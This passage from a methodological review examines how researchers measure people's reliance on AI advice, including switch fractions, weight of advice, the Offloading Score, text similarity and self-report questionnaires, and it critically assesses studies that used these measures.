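Over the first 20 dates, participants generally followed the model more often if they had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation between participants in the switch fraction, but only 3.6% of the variation in the agreement fraction. Agreement also includes coincidental matches, which vary from person to person and make the effect harder to detect.

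Participants then learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. Nearly all of them, all but 68, found out that the model had done better than they had. Average switching rose in every group over the remaining 20 dates. The stated accuracy now mattered less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in switching and 0.7% of the variation in agreement. Pairwise comparisons of the groups still showed five statistically significant differences in switching, but none in agreement.

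The experiment supports using the switch fraction when first answers are available, because it was more sensitive to a change that affected how people treated the advice. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often experts switch, because the participants were laypeople with little at stake. Even those who could earn a bonus received only $0.10 for each correct prediction.

### How many disagreements a study needs

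The switch fraction uses only disagreements, so it is less precise than a rate based on all cases. A 95% Wilson interval shows how imprecise it is by giving a range of underlying switching rates that fit the data reasonably well. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed switch fraction, n is the number of disagreements and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 8% to 42% for A, and from about 54% to 79% for B. The data are enough to tell the two users apart. But A could be someone who hardly ever gives way to the AI or someone who does so two times in five.

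The Wilson interval suits small samples better than the simpler p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). If A had never switched in 20 disagreements, the simpler formula would give a range from 0% to 0%, as if we could be certain that A never switches. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%.

Campagner and colleagues object to rates based only on disagreements because of this lack of precision. Dividing by all recommendations gives a narrower interval, but the rate is then limited by how often the user disagreed with the AI, which is the problem the switch fraction was meant to solve. A disagreed with the AI in only 20 of 100 cases, so A's rate could not exceed 20% even if A switched to the AI's answer every time.

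Researchers should therefore decide how many disagreements they need, then work out how many cases will produce them. Measuring one person's switch fraction to within 10 percentage points when it is near 50% takes just over 90 disagreements. At A's rate of disagreement with the AI, that requires about 460 cases, and at B's rate about 185. A pilot study without advice can show how often people are likely to disagree with the AI. Researchers can also select cases on which people and the AI tend to differ, but the result will then describe those cases and not ordinary use.

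Comparing groups takes far fewer cases per person than comparing individuals. In *Knowing About Knowing*, participants each solved 12 problems outside the tutorial phase. Their average switch fraction was 45%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The average rates of agreement and switching suggest that a typical participant first disagreed with the AI on about seven problems. If everyone had the same 45% probability of switching, seven disagreements each would still produce a standard deviation of about 19 points by chance, so much of the apparent difference between individuals may be noise.

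The averages of large groups are more reliable because much of this noise cancels out. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju calculated that they needed 244 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference among their four groups. They recruited 314, and 249 remained after they excluded those who failed an attention check.

Researchers must also decide whether to give equal weight to each user or to each disagreement. The mean of A's and B's switch fractions, which weights users equally, is 44%. Pooling the cases weights disagreements equally and gives 38 / 70, or 54%, because B contributed 50 of the 70 disagreements. Anyone who never disagreed with the AI has no switch fraction and drops out of the mean, so researchers should report how many people this excludes.

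### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

The switch fraction works poorly for numbers, because people often move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures the distance they move as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50. The user has moved 10 of the 20 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who copies it scores 1.

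Campagner and colleagues trace the measure to a 1997 paper on advice-taking by Harvey and Fischer and a 2004 definition by Yaniv. Narechania and colleagues instead credit *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which used it to compare advice from algorithms with advice from people.

Some answers produce values that are hard to interpret:

| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | After truncation |
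|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | undefined | excluded |

A user who goes past the advice may have taken it as a sign that their first estimate was much too low. A user who moves away from it may distrust the AI or may have noticed something new in the case. If the first estimate equals the advice, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If the first estimate is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large score. A user who moves from 58 to 63 after seeing advice of 60 scores 2.5, although the same change of 5 from a first estimate of 40 would score only 0.25.

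Researchers usually truncate extreme values, as Logg and colleagues did, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This stops a few cases with small gaps between the first answer and the advice from dominating the average, but it can also create the appearance of reliance. For example, someone who ignores the advice but makes a fresh guess each time might score 0.5 on one case and −0.5 on another. Their average is 0, but truncation raises it to 0.25. Researchers should report how many values they truncated and check whether their conclusion holds without truncation.

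Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which removes the minus sign that shows when a user moved away from the advice. A user who moves from 40 to 30 after seeing advice of 60 would then score 0.5, the same as one who moves to 50.

### The same advice with two labels

In their first experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. All participants then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the number was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's guesses. Participants whose final answer was accurate entered a draw for a $10 bonus.

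The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the label mentioned an algorithm and 0.30 when it mentioned only people. The advice was identical, so the label probably caused the difference. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and predicted romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26).

Both groups gave the advice too little weight. When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate strategy is generally to average it with one's own estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. The average of 415 guesses deserves more weight, and in this case it almost matched the true body weight of 164 pounds.

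The experiment is a good test of the label's effect, but a weaker guide to how people treat current AI systems. The algorithm's answer was a simple average that came with no explanation, and participants could not ask it questions. Each person also made only one pair of estimates, so the data can't show whether anyone consistently weighted the advice heavily or lightly.

### When an average hides different kinds of users

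An average weight of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved 45% of the way to the advice, or that 45% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. These two groups would need different help, because people in the first group compromise, while the second includes some who may not be checking the advice and others who get no benefit from it.

The standard deviation helps to distinguish these possibilities. It would be 0 if everyone moved by the same proportion, and about 0.50 if everyone either copied or ignored the advice. In Logg's algorithm group it was 0.37, so people differed a great deal, but at least some of them moved part of the way. A mean switch fraction can also hide differences between people. A and B have a mean of 44%, although neither of them switches about 44% of the time.

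Researchers can avoid the problem by showing the spread of individual results. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) does this for two measures of how strongly people responded to an algorithm's risk scores. People responded much more when advised on only some of their predictions than when advised on all of them. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the experiment presented the algorithm. Still, a study that gives advice on every case may underestimate how strongly people respond to a product that gives it only occasionally.

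### Advice that confirms the first answer

Neither measure detects the effect of advice that confirms what the user already thought, though such advice may change what the user does. Without advice, a doctor who is 60% sure that a mole is harmless might order a biopsy. If an AI system agrees with her, she might send the patient home instead, even though her diagnosis is the same.

Most of A's cases are of this kind, so A's low switch fraction tells us nothing about the effect of the advice in them.

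Asking users how confident they are before and after the advice is a partial remedy. Campagner and colleagues include changes in confidence in their definition of AI influence. Logg and colleagues asked participants how likely their estimate was to be within 10 pounds of the truth. Average confidence rose from 71% to 80% in the algorithm group and from 71% to 75% in the other group. But these averages include people who changed their estimates. To study confirmation, researchers should calculate the change only for cases where the first answer already matched the advice.

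A rise in confidence after such a match can be reasonable. B's first answers were right in 60 of 100 cases overall, but in 45 of the 50 cases where they matched the AI's, so B should be about 90% sure when the AI agrees, rather than 60%. For A the justified increase is smaller, from 80% to about 88%. A rise in confidence may mean that the advice had an effect, but it doesn't show that the user relied on it too much.

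Confidence ratings also leave a user who starts at 95% little room to move up, and they do not show whether the user stopped checking the case. Confidence and decisions can also respond to different things. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a warm tone and explanations adapted to the participant's background each reduced how far an AI assistant shifted people's confidence in an expert assessment, but neither detectably changed their decisions. Researchers should therefore report both the change in confidence and the switch fraction rather than combine them into one score.

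### Changes that a second look would have caused anyway

A user who sees a case twice may notice a mistake the second time without any help. If there are only two possible answers and the user's first answer differed from the AI's, every such correction counts as a switch to the AI's answer. Weight of advice has a similar problem. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 250 pounds may choose a lower number after looking at the photograph again, and if the advice is 163 pounds, the change will look like a response to the advice.

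Researchers can estimate how often people would switch to the AI's answer without advice by having a control group answer each case twice without seeing any. They take the cases in which the control group's first answer differed from the AI's and calculate how often the second answer matched it. If that happened in 10% of such cases, a second look alone would account for about 2 of A's 4 switches and 5 of B's 34. This correction assumes that A and B reconsider their answers as often as the control group does, which researchers cannot confirm for any one person from this experiment.

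*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of language models that revise their answers, separates the effects of reflection, of learning that an unnamed source disagrees, and of learning who the source is. The same design would work with people and could show, for example, whether users change their answers because the advice comes from an AI system or because any disagreement makes them doubt themselves.

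This kind of control group matters less when researchers only want to compare two kinds of advice, because random assignment should cancel out the effect of a second look, as it does with coincidental agreement. The difference between weights of 0.45 and 0.30 is therefore good evidence that the label mattered. The 0.45 is weaker evidence of how much the advice moved people, because some might have revised their estimates in the same direction without it.

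## Measuring adoption in writing, coding and other open-ended work

The switch fraction and the weight of advice require a user to give an answer, see one recommendation and answer again. Someone who writes a report or a program with a chatbot rarely works this way. She may exchange thirty messages with it, and each reply may contain several suggestions. She often has no first answer, because she is asking about something she doesn't know. She may copy one paragraph of a reply, reword another and take only an idea from a third, so neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes what she did. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's output can be partly correct or subjective, which makes it hard to say whether she was right to use it.

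Researchers can instead judge each conversation as a whole. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Students Rely on AI?* with 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT to work on quiz problems in autumn 2023. They used the language model GPT-4o to label whether the student followed ChatGPT's advice. Students did so in about 52% of conversations, according to these labels. The labels matched those of human experts more than 85% of the time, but the researchers checked this on fewer than 30 conversations.

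One of the paper's examples shows why such labels are hard to assign. A student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvin. The paper classifies this as following correct advice and still failing, but its explanation describes the student as not following the advice. Both descriptions are defensible, since the student used the formula but misapplied it.

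### The share of AI output that users keep

Another approach is to measure how much of the AI's output ends up in the finished product. Researchers can divide this amount by the AI's total output, which shows how selective the user was, or by the size of the finished product, which shows how much the AI contributed to it. Suppose an AI system writes 200 lines of code and a programmer keeps 60 of them in a program of 300 lines. She kept 30% of the AI's output, and 20% of her program came from the AI. If the AI had written 1,000 lines and she had kept the same 60, the first figure would fall to 6% but the second would still be 20%.

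Either calculation requires knowing who wrote each line. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimated this from interaction traces, which are recordings of user actions such as prompts, clicks, keystrokes and pasting. They credited a line to the developer if it matched text the developer had typed, and to the AI if it arrived in a large paste or the recording suggested that the developer had applied the AI's proposed changes. Some lines had no clear origin, so the researchers calculated a strict and a looser version of the share. Both led to the same conclusions.

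These rules can misattribute code. Code pasted from a manual may count as the AI's, and AI code that a developer retypes by hand may count as the developer's. The share of AI code also leaves out the AI's other contributions. If a developer asked the AI to design the program and explain every error but wrote each line himself, his share would be zero even though he relied on the AI throughout.

### Similarity between the AI's text and the user's

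Writers can borrow an AI's wording or structure without copying whole sentences. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried to measure this borrowing by comparing finished texts with an AI's suggestion. They asked 47 people to read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", about a man who waits for an old friend, and then do two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task, participants judged whether the man was wise to wait, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from the friend's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline with a short note on what to focus on.

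The simplest of their four measures is Jaccard similarity, which is based on shared words:

Jaccard similarity = different words that appear in both texts / different words that appear in either text

If the AI writes "Bob was loyal but misguided" and the user writes "Bob was loyal and brave", the texts share three of their seven distinct words, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The other measures compare structure (using words tagged with their grammatical roles), meaning (using a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers) and sentiment (whether the texts are positive, negative or neutral).

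People who write about the same story produce similar texts even without an AI, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Had not seen it | Had seen it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

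People who saw the suggestion scored 0.676 for similarity in meaning to it, and people who had never seen it scored 0.642. Without that second score as a baseline, the first would look like heavy borrowing. The baseline accounts for similarity that would occur without the suggestion, just as it does for coincidental agreement.

The remaining differences are too small to show whether any one person used the suggestion. Seeing it raised word similarity by 0.015 on average, about half the standard deviation among people who had not seen it (0.031). Someone with an unusually high score may have chosen the same words as the AI independently. The group results are also tentative, since Welzel and Vincent tested several related measures and describe their analysis as exploratory.

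Most of the increase came from the analytical task, where similarity in words rose from 0.104 to 0.128. In the creative task, only sentiment rose significantly. Yet 22 participants reported using the outline in the creative task, compared with 15 who reported using the complete answer in the analytical task. An outline can help people decide what to write without giving them many words to reuse, so comparing texts may miss much of its influence. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two tasks differed in more than the form of the suggestion.

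Jaccard similarity also depends on length. If a writer copies a whole suggestion containing 100 distinct words into an essay with 300 others, the score is only 0.25. Researchers who are mainly interested in copying can instead divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the suggestion, which gives 1 in this case.

### Time and number of interactions

Many products already log how long people use an AI system and how many messages they send, but these figures are hard to interpret. A developer who tells the AI to build an entire app sends one message, while another who asks twenty narrow questions and writes the code herself sends twenty. The second developer has the higher message count, but she probably relied on the AI less. Time has a similar problem, because a minute spent checking the AI's answer counts as much as a minute spent waiting for the AI to do the work.

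Activity logs can still provide evidence of adoption when researchers combine several measures. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they could predict in which conversations GPT-4o had labelled the student as following ChatGPT's advice. One model used only behavioural measures, including the time students took, the complexity of the language and how closely their prompts resembled the quiz question. It was right for about 78% of conversations it had not seen, compared with 52% for always guessing that the student followed the advice. In another model, which also used the text of the conversations, the resemblance between prompt and question was the most informative measure, followed by time. However, the test set contained only about 63 conversations, and GPT-4o's labels may be wrong.

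### Delegation and adoption

A user can also let an AI act before seeing what it will produce. A programmer who tells a coding agent to fix a bug and leaves for lunch has delegated the task. If she reads the proposed fix when she returns and keeps it, she has also adopted the output. Either decision can be a mistake on its own, and Ibrahim and colleagues count undesirable delegation as overreliance too.

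Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both decisions in a quiz tournament. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played 24 matches. Before each game, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To measure delegation, the researchers used questions that a moderator reads aloud, with clues that gradually become easier. The first player to buzz answers, and a wrong answer prevents the whole team from trying again. The AI teammates could buzz and answer without asking anyone. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted meant letting it answer for the team.

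A second kind of question measured adoption through a two-step protocol, in which the team saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving its final answer.

Teams could refuse to delegate to an AI and still adopt its answers, because a muted AI kept making suggestions on the second kind of question. In one game, a team muted its AI immediately after it buzzed early and answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ. A measure of adoption alone would not have captured the team's decision to stop delegating.

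The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round. In about half of the adoption decisions, teams had no answer of their own or were unsure of it, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. But 73% of muting decisions came later than would have been best in hindsight, so teams often delegated to an AI for too long.

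The delegation results have two weaknesses as a measure of reliance. A team that forgot to mute an AI looks the same as a team that chose to let it answer. The results also record decisions by teams of up to three people, so they do not show how much any individual player was willing to delegate.

### How the Offloading Score works

Padmakumar and colleagues combine delegation and adoption into one measure by asking how much work the AI saved the user. They record a session and divide it into steps, such as "manually debugged the page layout" or "asked the AI to design the database". A language model then identifies the steps that involved AI and estimates, for each one, what steps an average user would have taken to reach the same goal without it. The formula for the score is:

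Offloading Score = (m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps the user actually took and m is the estimated number without AI. A score of 0 means that the AI saved no steps, and a score near 1 means that it saved almost all of them.

Suppose two programmers each build a small website in 10 steps and use AI in 2 of them. One has the AI write a page layout and a search function. The other asks it for the name of a command and the meaning of an error message.

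| | AI writes layout and search function | AI answers two small questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without AI | 8 | 8 |
| Steps with AI | 2 | 2 |
| Observed steps (n) | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated steps to replace the AI's help | 12 | 4 |
| Estimated steps without AI (m) | 20 | 12 |
| Offloading Score | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The two programmers would appear equally reliant if we only counted their AI interactions. Their Offloading Scores differ because the layout and the search function would have taken much more work to produce by hand.

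The researchers also had a language model label what users asked for in each step with AI (such as planning or carrying out a task) and whether they reused the output directly, adapted it, questioned it or rejected it. They instructed the model to label output as rejected if there was no visible sign that the user had used it. A developer who learned something from a reply but didn't act on it soon afterwards would therefore count as having rejected it.

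### Testing the score under time pressure

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited 40 freelance developers who regularly used AI coding tools. Each developer built one of four small web apps, such as a recipe finder or a project planner, using any AI tools they liked. Half of them, chosen at random, had one hour, and the other half had four. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

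| Measure | 1-hour limit | 4-hour limit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code that came from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported cognitive load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |

The Offloading Score was about 46% higher for developers with one hour than for those with four (the paper's abstract gives 43%), and it was higher on average within each of the four tasks. Developers with one hour also had a larger share of interactions labeled as direct reuse of the AI's output, at 25.6% compared with 11.9% for those with four hours.

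Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their Offloading Score is more sensitive than existing measures, but the evidence for this is weak. The share of AI code was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and with only 20 people per group, a real difference of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers also report that the time limit had a correlation of 0.37 with the Offloading Score and only 0.17 with the share of AI code. But with two groups of 20, the p-value of 0.072 for the share of AI code corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, so the gap between the measures may be smaller than reported.

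The last row of the table shows that the share of steps involving AI also differed significantly between the groups, and this share can be calculated without estimating what users would have done without AI. The researchers report it as a description of the sessions and do not compare it with their score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the estimated steps, the most complicated part of the method, made the measure more sensitive.

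The comparison with self-reports is weaker still, because the cognitive load question was about how mentally demanding the task was. A developer under time pressure could hand more work to the AI and find the task just as demanding. Another survey question, about how the developer and the AI had divided the thinking, was closer to perceived reliance. Its correlation with the Offloading Score was 0.23, which could easily be chance in a sample of 40. The researchers do not report whether answers to this question differed between the one-hour and four-hour groups, so the experiment cannot show that self-reported reliance fails to detect the effect of time pressure.

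The test also assumes that a shorter time limit increased reliance in this experiment. A shorter limit could raise the score without increasing reliance, because someone who skips the final polishing will score higher even if they use AI in exactly the same way. Developers used AI in about the same number of steps in both groups (17 with one hour and 18 with four), but those with one hour took fewer steps overall (150 compared with 176). A rough calculation from the averages suggests that this would raise the score only from 0.31 to about 0.34, so it probably explains a small part of the difference in scores.

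### How reliable are the estimated steps?

The score is only as good as the estimate of what users would have done without AI. The researchers asked 20 of the developers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether estimated steps from their own sessions were a reasonable alternative. They report that over 85% were plausible, but this includes ratings of 3, the neutral midpoint. Just over 60% received a 4 or 5. They also found that the estimated workflows were more similar to those of people doing the same task than to those of people doing other tasks. This suggests that the model describes the right kind of work, but neither check directly tests the number of steps, which determines the score.

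An example on the website for *Offloading Score* suggests that the method can count the same work twice. A developer building a recipe app asked an AI how to add a search feature and read its plan. The method's model estimated that this one step would have taken seven steps without AI, including writing the search function, connecting it to the page and testing it. But the developer then began implementing the plan and tested the result, and those steps were already in the observed total. The estimate therefore overstates how much work the AI saved, which was mostly planning.

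The method may also give high scores to careful users. Steps in which developers questioned or debugged the AI's output had the longest estimated alternatives, with a higher median than steps in which they reused it directly. A developer who keeps challenging the AI could score higher than one who pastes in its first answer. The score also cannot fall below zero, even if the AI wasted the user's time, because the method replaces every AI step with at least one human step.

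Two further assumptions limit what the score can show about an individual. The score counts every step as equal effort, though thinking through a design may take longer than several edits and not show on the screen. It also compares everyone with an average user. An expert might have needed two steps where the model estimates seven, while a beginner might not have managed the task. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They chose an average user because a short recording is too little to reliably tailor estimates to one person.

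### Heavy reliance and understanding of the code

After the task, the developers answered ten questions about how their app worked, such as how it stored data. A language model scored each answer against the code, from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (fully correct). The researchers treated an average of 0.33, the score for a partially correct answer, as the minimum for adequate understanding.

Developers with higher Offloading Scores were slightly less likely to reach this level, but the correlation was only −0.145, too weak to rule out chance. The researchers then set aside a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had moderate to high scores and understood their code well. Among the rest, the correlation between the Offloading Score and understanding was −0.440. This figure needs caution because the researchers identified the cluster after seeing the data, and removing people who are high on both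 measures almost automatically makes a negative correlation stronger.

The survey answers give a better reason to think that the cluster that understood its code well is real. Five of its 11 members reported using AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work in a long exchange with the AI. Among developers who relied heavily on AI but understood their code poorly, four of seven reported that they could have done the work themselves and had used AI out of habit or to save time. Interviews showed that some of this group had not realised the AI had added certain features. The numbers are small, but these answers suggest that people's reason for using AI affects how much they learn from it. The highest Offloading Score in the cluster that understood its code well was 0.65, far above the average even for developers with one hour.

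## Asking users how much they relied on the AI

Screen recordings showed what the developers did with AI, but researchers needed a survey to find out why. Researchers can also survey people about how much they relied on an AI system. Many questions that seem to measure reliance actually measure something else, and even a well-chosen question is hard for users to answer accurately.

### Which questions measure perceived reliance

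Questionnaires about AI often combine questions about past reliance, trust, plans to rely on the system in future, and workload. Only the questions about past reliance measure perceived reliance. A quick test is whether someone who ignored all the AI's advice could honestly agree with the statement. That person could not agree with "I relied on the AI's answers", but might still trust the AI, plan to use it tomorrow or find the task easy.

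Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked about both past reliance and trust. The table shows one item from their questionnaire on each, an item on intended reliance from the study of industrial decisions in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, and a question from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire.

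| What the question measures | Sample item | Source | Perceived reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past reliance | "I always chose the AI's suggestion" | Vasconcelos and colleagues | yes |
| Trust | "I can depend on the AI" | Vasconcelos and colleagues | no |
| Intended reliance | "make a subsequent decision based solely on the information" from the system | *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* | no |
| Workload | how mentally demanding the task was | NASA-TLX | no |

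A questionnaire item that uses the word "rely" doesn't necessarily measure reliance. Another of Vasconcelos's trust items, "I can rely on the AI to behave in consistent ways", measures a belief about the AI, and a person who never used its suggestions could agree with it.

In the main experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. At the end, participants chose one of four descriptions of how they had used the AI: they had solved the mazes without it, solved them first and then compared answers, looked at the suggestion first and then checked it, or always chosen the suggestion.

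This question can distinguish someone who checks the AI's suggestion from someone who accepts it blindly, even though both will choose the same exit when the AI is right. But participants could pick only one description, so a person who solved the small mazes alone and accepted the AI's answer on the large ones had no accurate option. The question also works badly in a two-step protocol, where everyone answers before seeing the advice. Users A and B would probably both say that they solved the cases first and then compared answers, although A switched in 4 cases and B in 34.

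Other scales focus on how carefully people use AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students solved 14 programming problems and assessed their own "overreliance" with four items. These covered whether they accepted suggestions without understanding them, used them immediately out of habit, questioned them first, and checked them against their own knowledge. The items concern past reliance, but "overreliance" is too strong a label, because students cannot report how often they accepted wrong advice if they don't know which advice was wrong.

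*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a similar scale by Hou and colleagues that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Scores on such scales are a poor measure of how much someone relies on AI, because a person who checks every suggestion may still take most of her answers from it.

### Intentions and workload

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries completed three tasks with either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. After each task, they rated how likely they would be to act on the system's information alone, after getting a colleague's second opinion, and after checking it with another tool. The researchers asked about intentions partly because a dashboard displays data but gives no advice for users to accept or reject. The ratings let them compare both systems on the same scale.

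People's plans can differ from what they do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56. They asked one group whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and gave another group the tasks with an optional chatbot. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, but the second used it for 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

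Yu and colleagues conclude that people use AI more than they think. That goes beyond their data, since nobody who did the tasks had to estimate their own use. In the experiment, people used a chatbot placed next to the task more often than other people's stated preferences predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that intended reliance predicts actual use, but it does not show that people misreport their use afterwards.

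Workload is a less direct measure of reliance, because a task can feel easy for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The NASA-TLX also includes questions about how rushed and how successful people felt. Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload than those who used the dashboard, but they were no more willing to act on the tool's information alone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used AI reported 0.61 points less effort on a 7-point scale, although they took about as long as people without it.

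### What users have to do to answer

Suppose a user has judged 100 cases and now has to rate the statement "I relied on the AI's answers" from 1 to 7. She must remember the cases, work out how the AI affected her answers, combine these effects into an overall judgement and turn it into a number, and she can make a mistake at each step.

A memory experiment shows how the first two steps can fail. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped them with half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they read their sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own or made with AI support.

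Participants recognised nearly all the sentences they had produced entirely alone, but only about 88% of those where the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence. People may therefore forget some of the cases where they relied on the AI most, which would lower their ratings of how much they relied on it.

They made many more mistakes about where the ideas had come from:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
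|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% |
| Alone | With AI | 64% |
| With AI | Alone | 38% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% |

Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they usually remembered the idea as their own too. They may have judged the idea by the sentence in front of them, which would produce correct answers only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. Participants also overestimated how many ideas they had attributed correctly, so a user's confidence in her answer is weak evidence that it is right.

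These errors should be smaller when people answer the questionnaire right after the task. They matter more in surveys about the past month or semester, especially when people edit AI text or develop the AI's ideas themselves, as many writers do.

Even a user with a perfect memory has to judge what she would have done without the AI. A's first answer matched the advice in 80 cases, and A may not know whether the advice affected those decisions. Research on time savings suggests that people are poor at judging what AI does for them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, one group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task on average. When other people did the tasks, those with AI were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The predictions for working alone were close (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but people expected tasks with AI to take 43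 seconds, and they took 86.

These were predictions, and people might judge better after using the AI. Yu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to complete two tasks either with AI or alone. Participants then did further easy tasks and rated whether these were faster to do without AI. Those who had started with AI were less likely to agree, even though AI had slowed people by about 10 seconds on easy tasks in the earlier experiment. Using AI did not correct this misjudgment and seems to have made it worse.

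Someone who overestimates how much time the AI saved her may also overstate how much she relied on it, though time saved and reliance are not the same. Someone who remembers the AI's ideas as her own will understate her reliance. Because the errors can go in either direction, researchers cannot correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The user then has to combine the cases into a single rating, which is difficult because people use AI in different ways for different work. All 14 students interviewed for *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) described several kinds of reliance that varied between tasks.

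A statement like "I relied on the AI's answers" also doesn't specify which cases to count. B switched to the AI's answer in 34 of the 100 cases, all of them among the 50 where B's first answer differed from the advice. B could therefore reasonably report relying on the AI a third or two thirds of the time. A could report 4% of all cases, 20% of the cases where A's first answer differed, or even 84% by counting every final answer that matched the advice.

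Finally, the user has to choose a number, and a 6 has no agreed meaning. She may compare herself with colleagues, with her own expectations or with the middle of the scale. She may also be reluctant to admit how much she relied on the AI. The students in the interviews said they had relied on AI uncritically only in the past. They may have become more careful, or they may not have wanted to admit to a habit that universities disapprove of.

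Randomly assigning users to groups should balance out differences in how people use the scale. But a change to the product may change users' answers without changing how much they rely on the AI. If a new display highlights every sentence the AI wrote, users may report more reliance because they notice how much it wrote.

### Can a questionnaire change later reliance?

Answering questions about a behaviour can change the behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. A user who has just rated her trust in an AI system might start checking its advice more carefully, so the researchers would then be measuring reliance that their own question had changed.

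In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 149 participants who judged patterns in Kandinsky Figures (images made of simple geometric shapes). An AI system gave them recommendations. Participants did the task in two blocks and filled in either a short or a longer trust questionnaire before the first or second block. The researchers could therefore compare first-block participants who had already answered the questionnaire with those who had not.

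The questionnaire had no detectable effect on how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took. Their reliance matched how reliable they had been told the AI was, and was only weakly related to their trust ratings.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to measure trust before a task, but it does not rule out a small effect. If about half the participants answered before each block, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of slightly under half a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Schrills and colleagues also did not test what happens when people answer a question about their own reliance after every case. Repeated questions draw people's attention to their reliance, so they could have a stronger effect than one questionnaire about trust.

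### What self-reports can add

Self-reports can reveal influence that doesn't appear in the answer or the text. For example, a doctor might skip a biopsy because the AI agrees with her. Researchers could record whether she orders the biopsy, but only if they had thought to do so beforehand.

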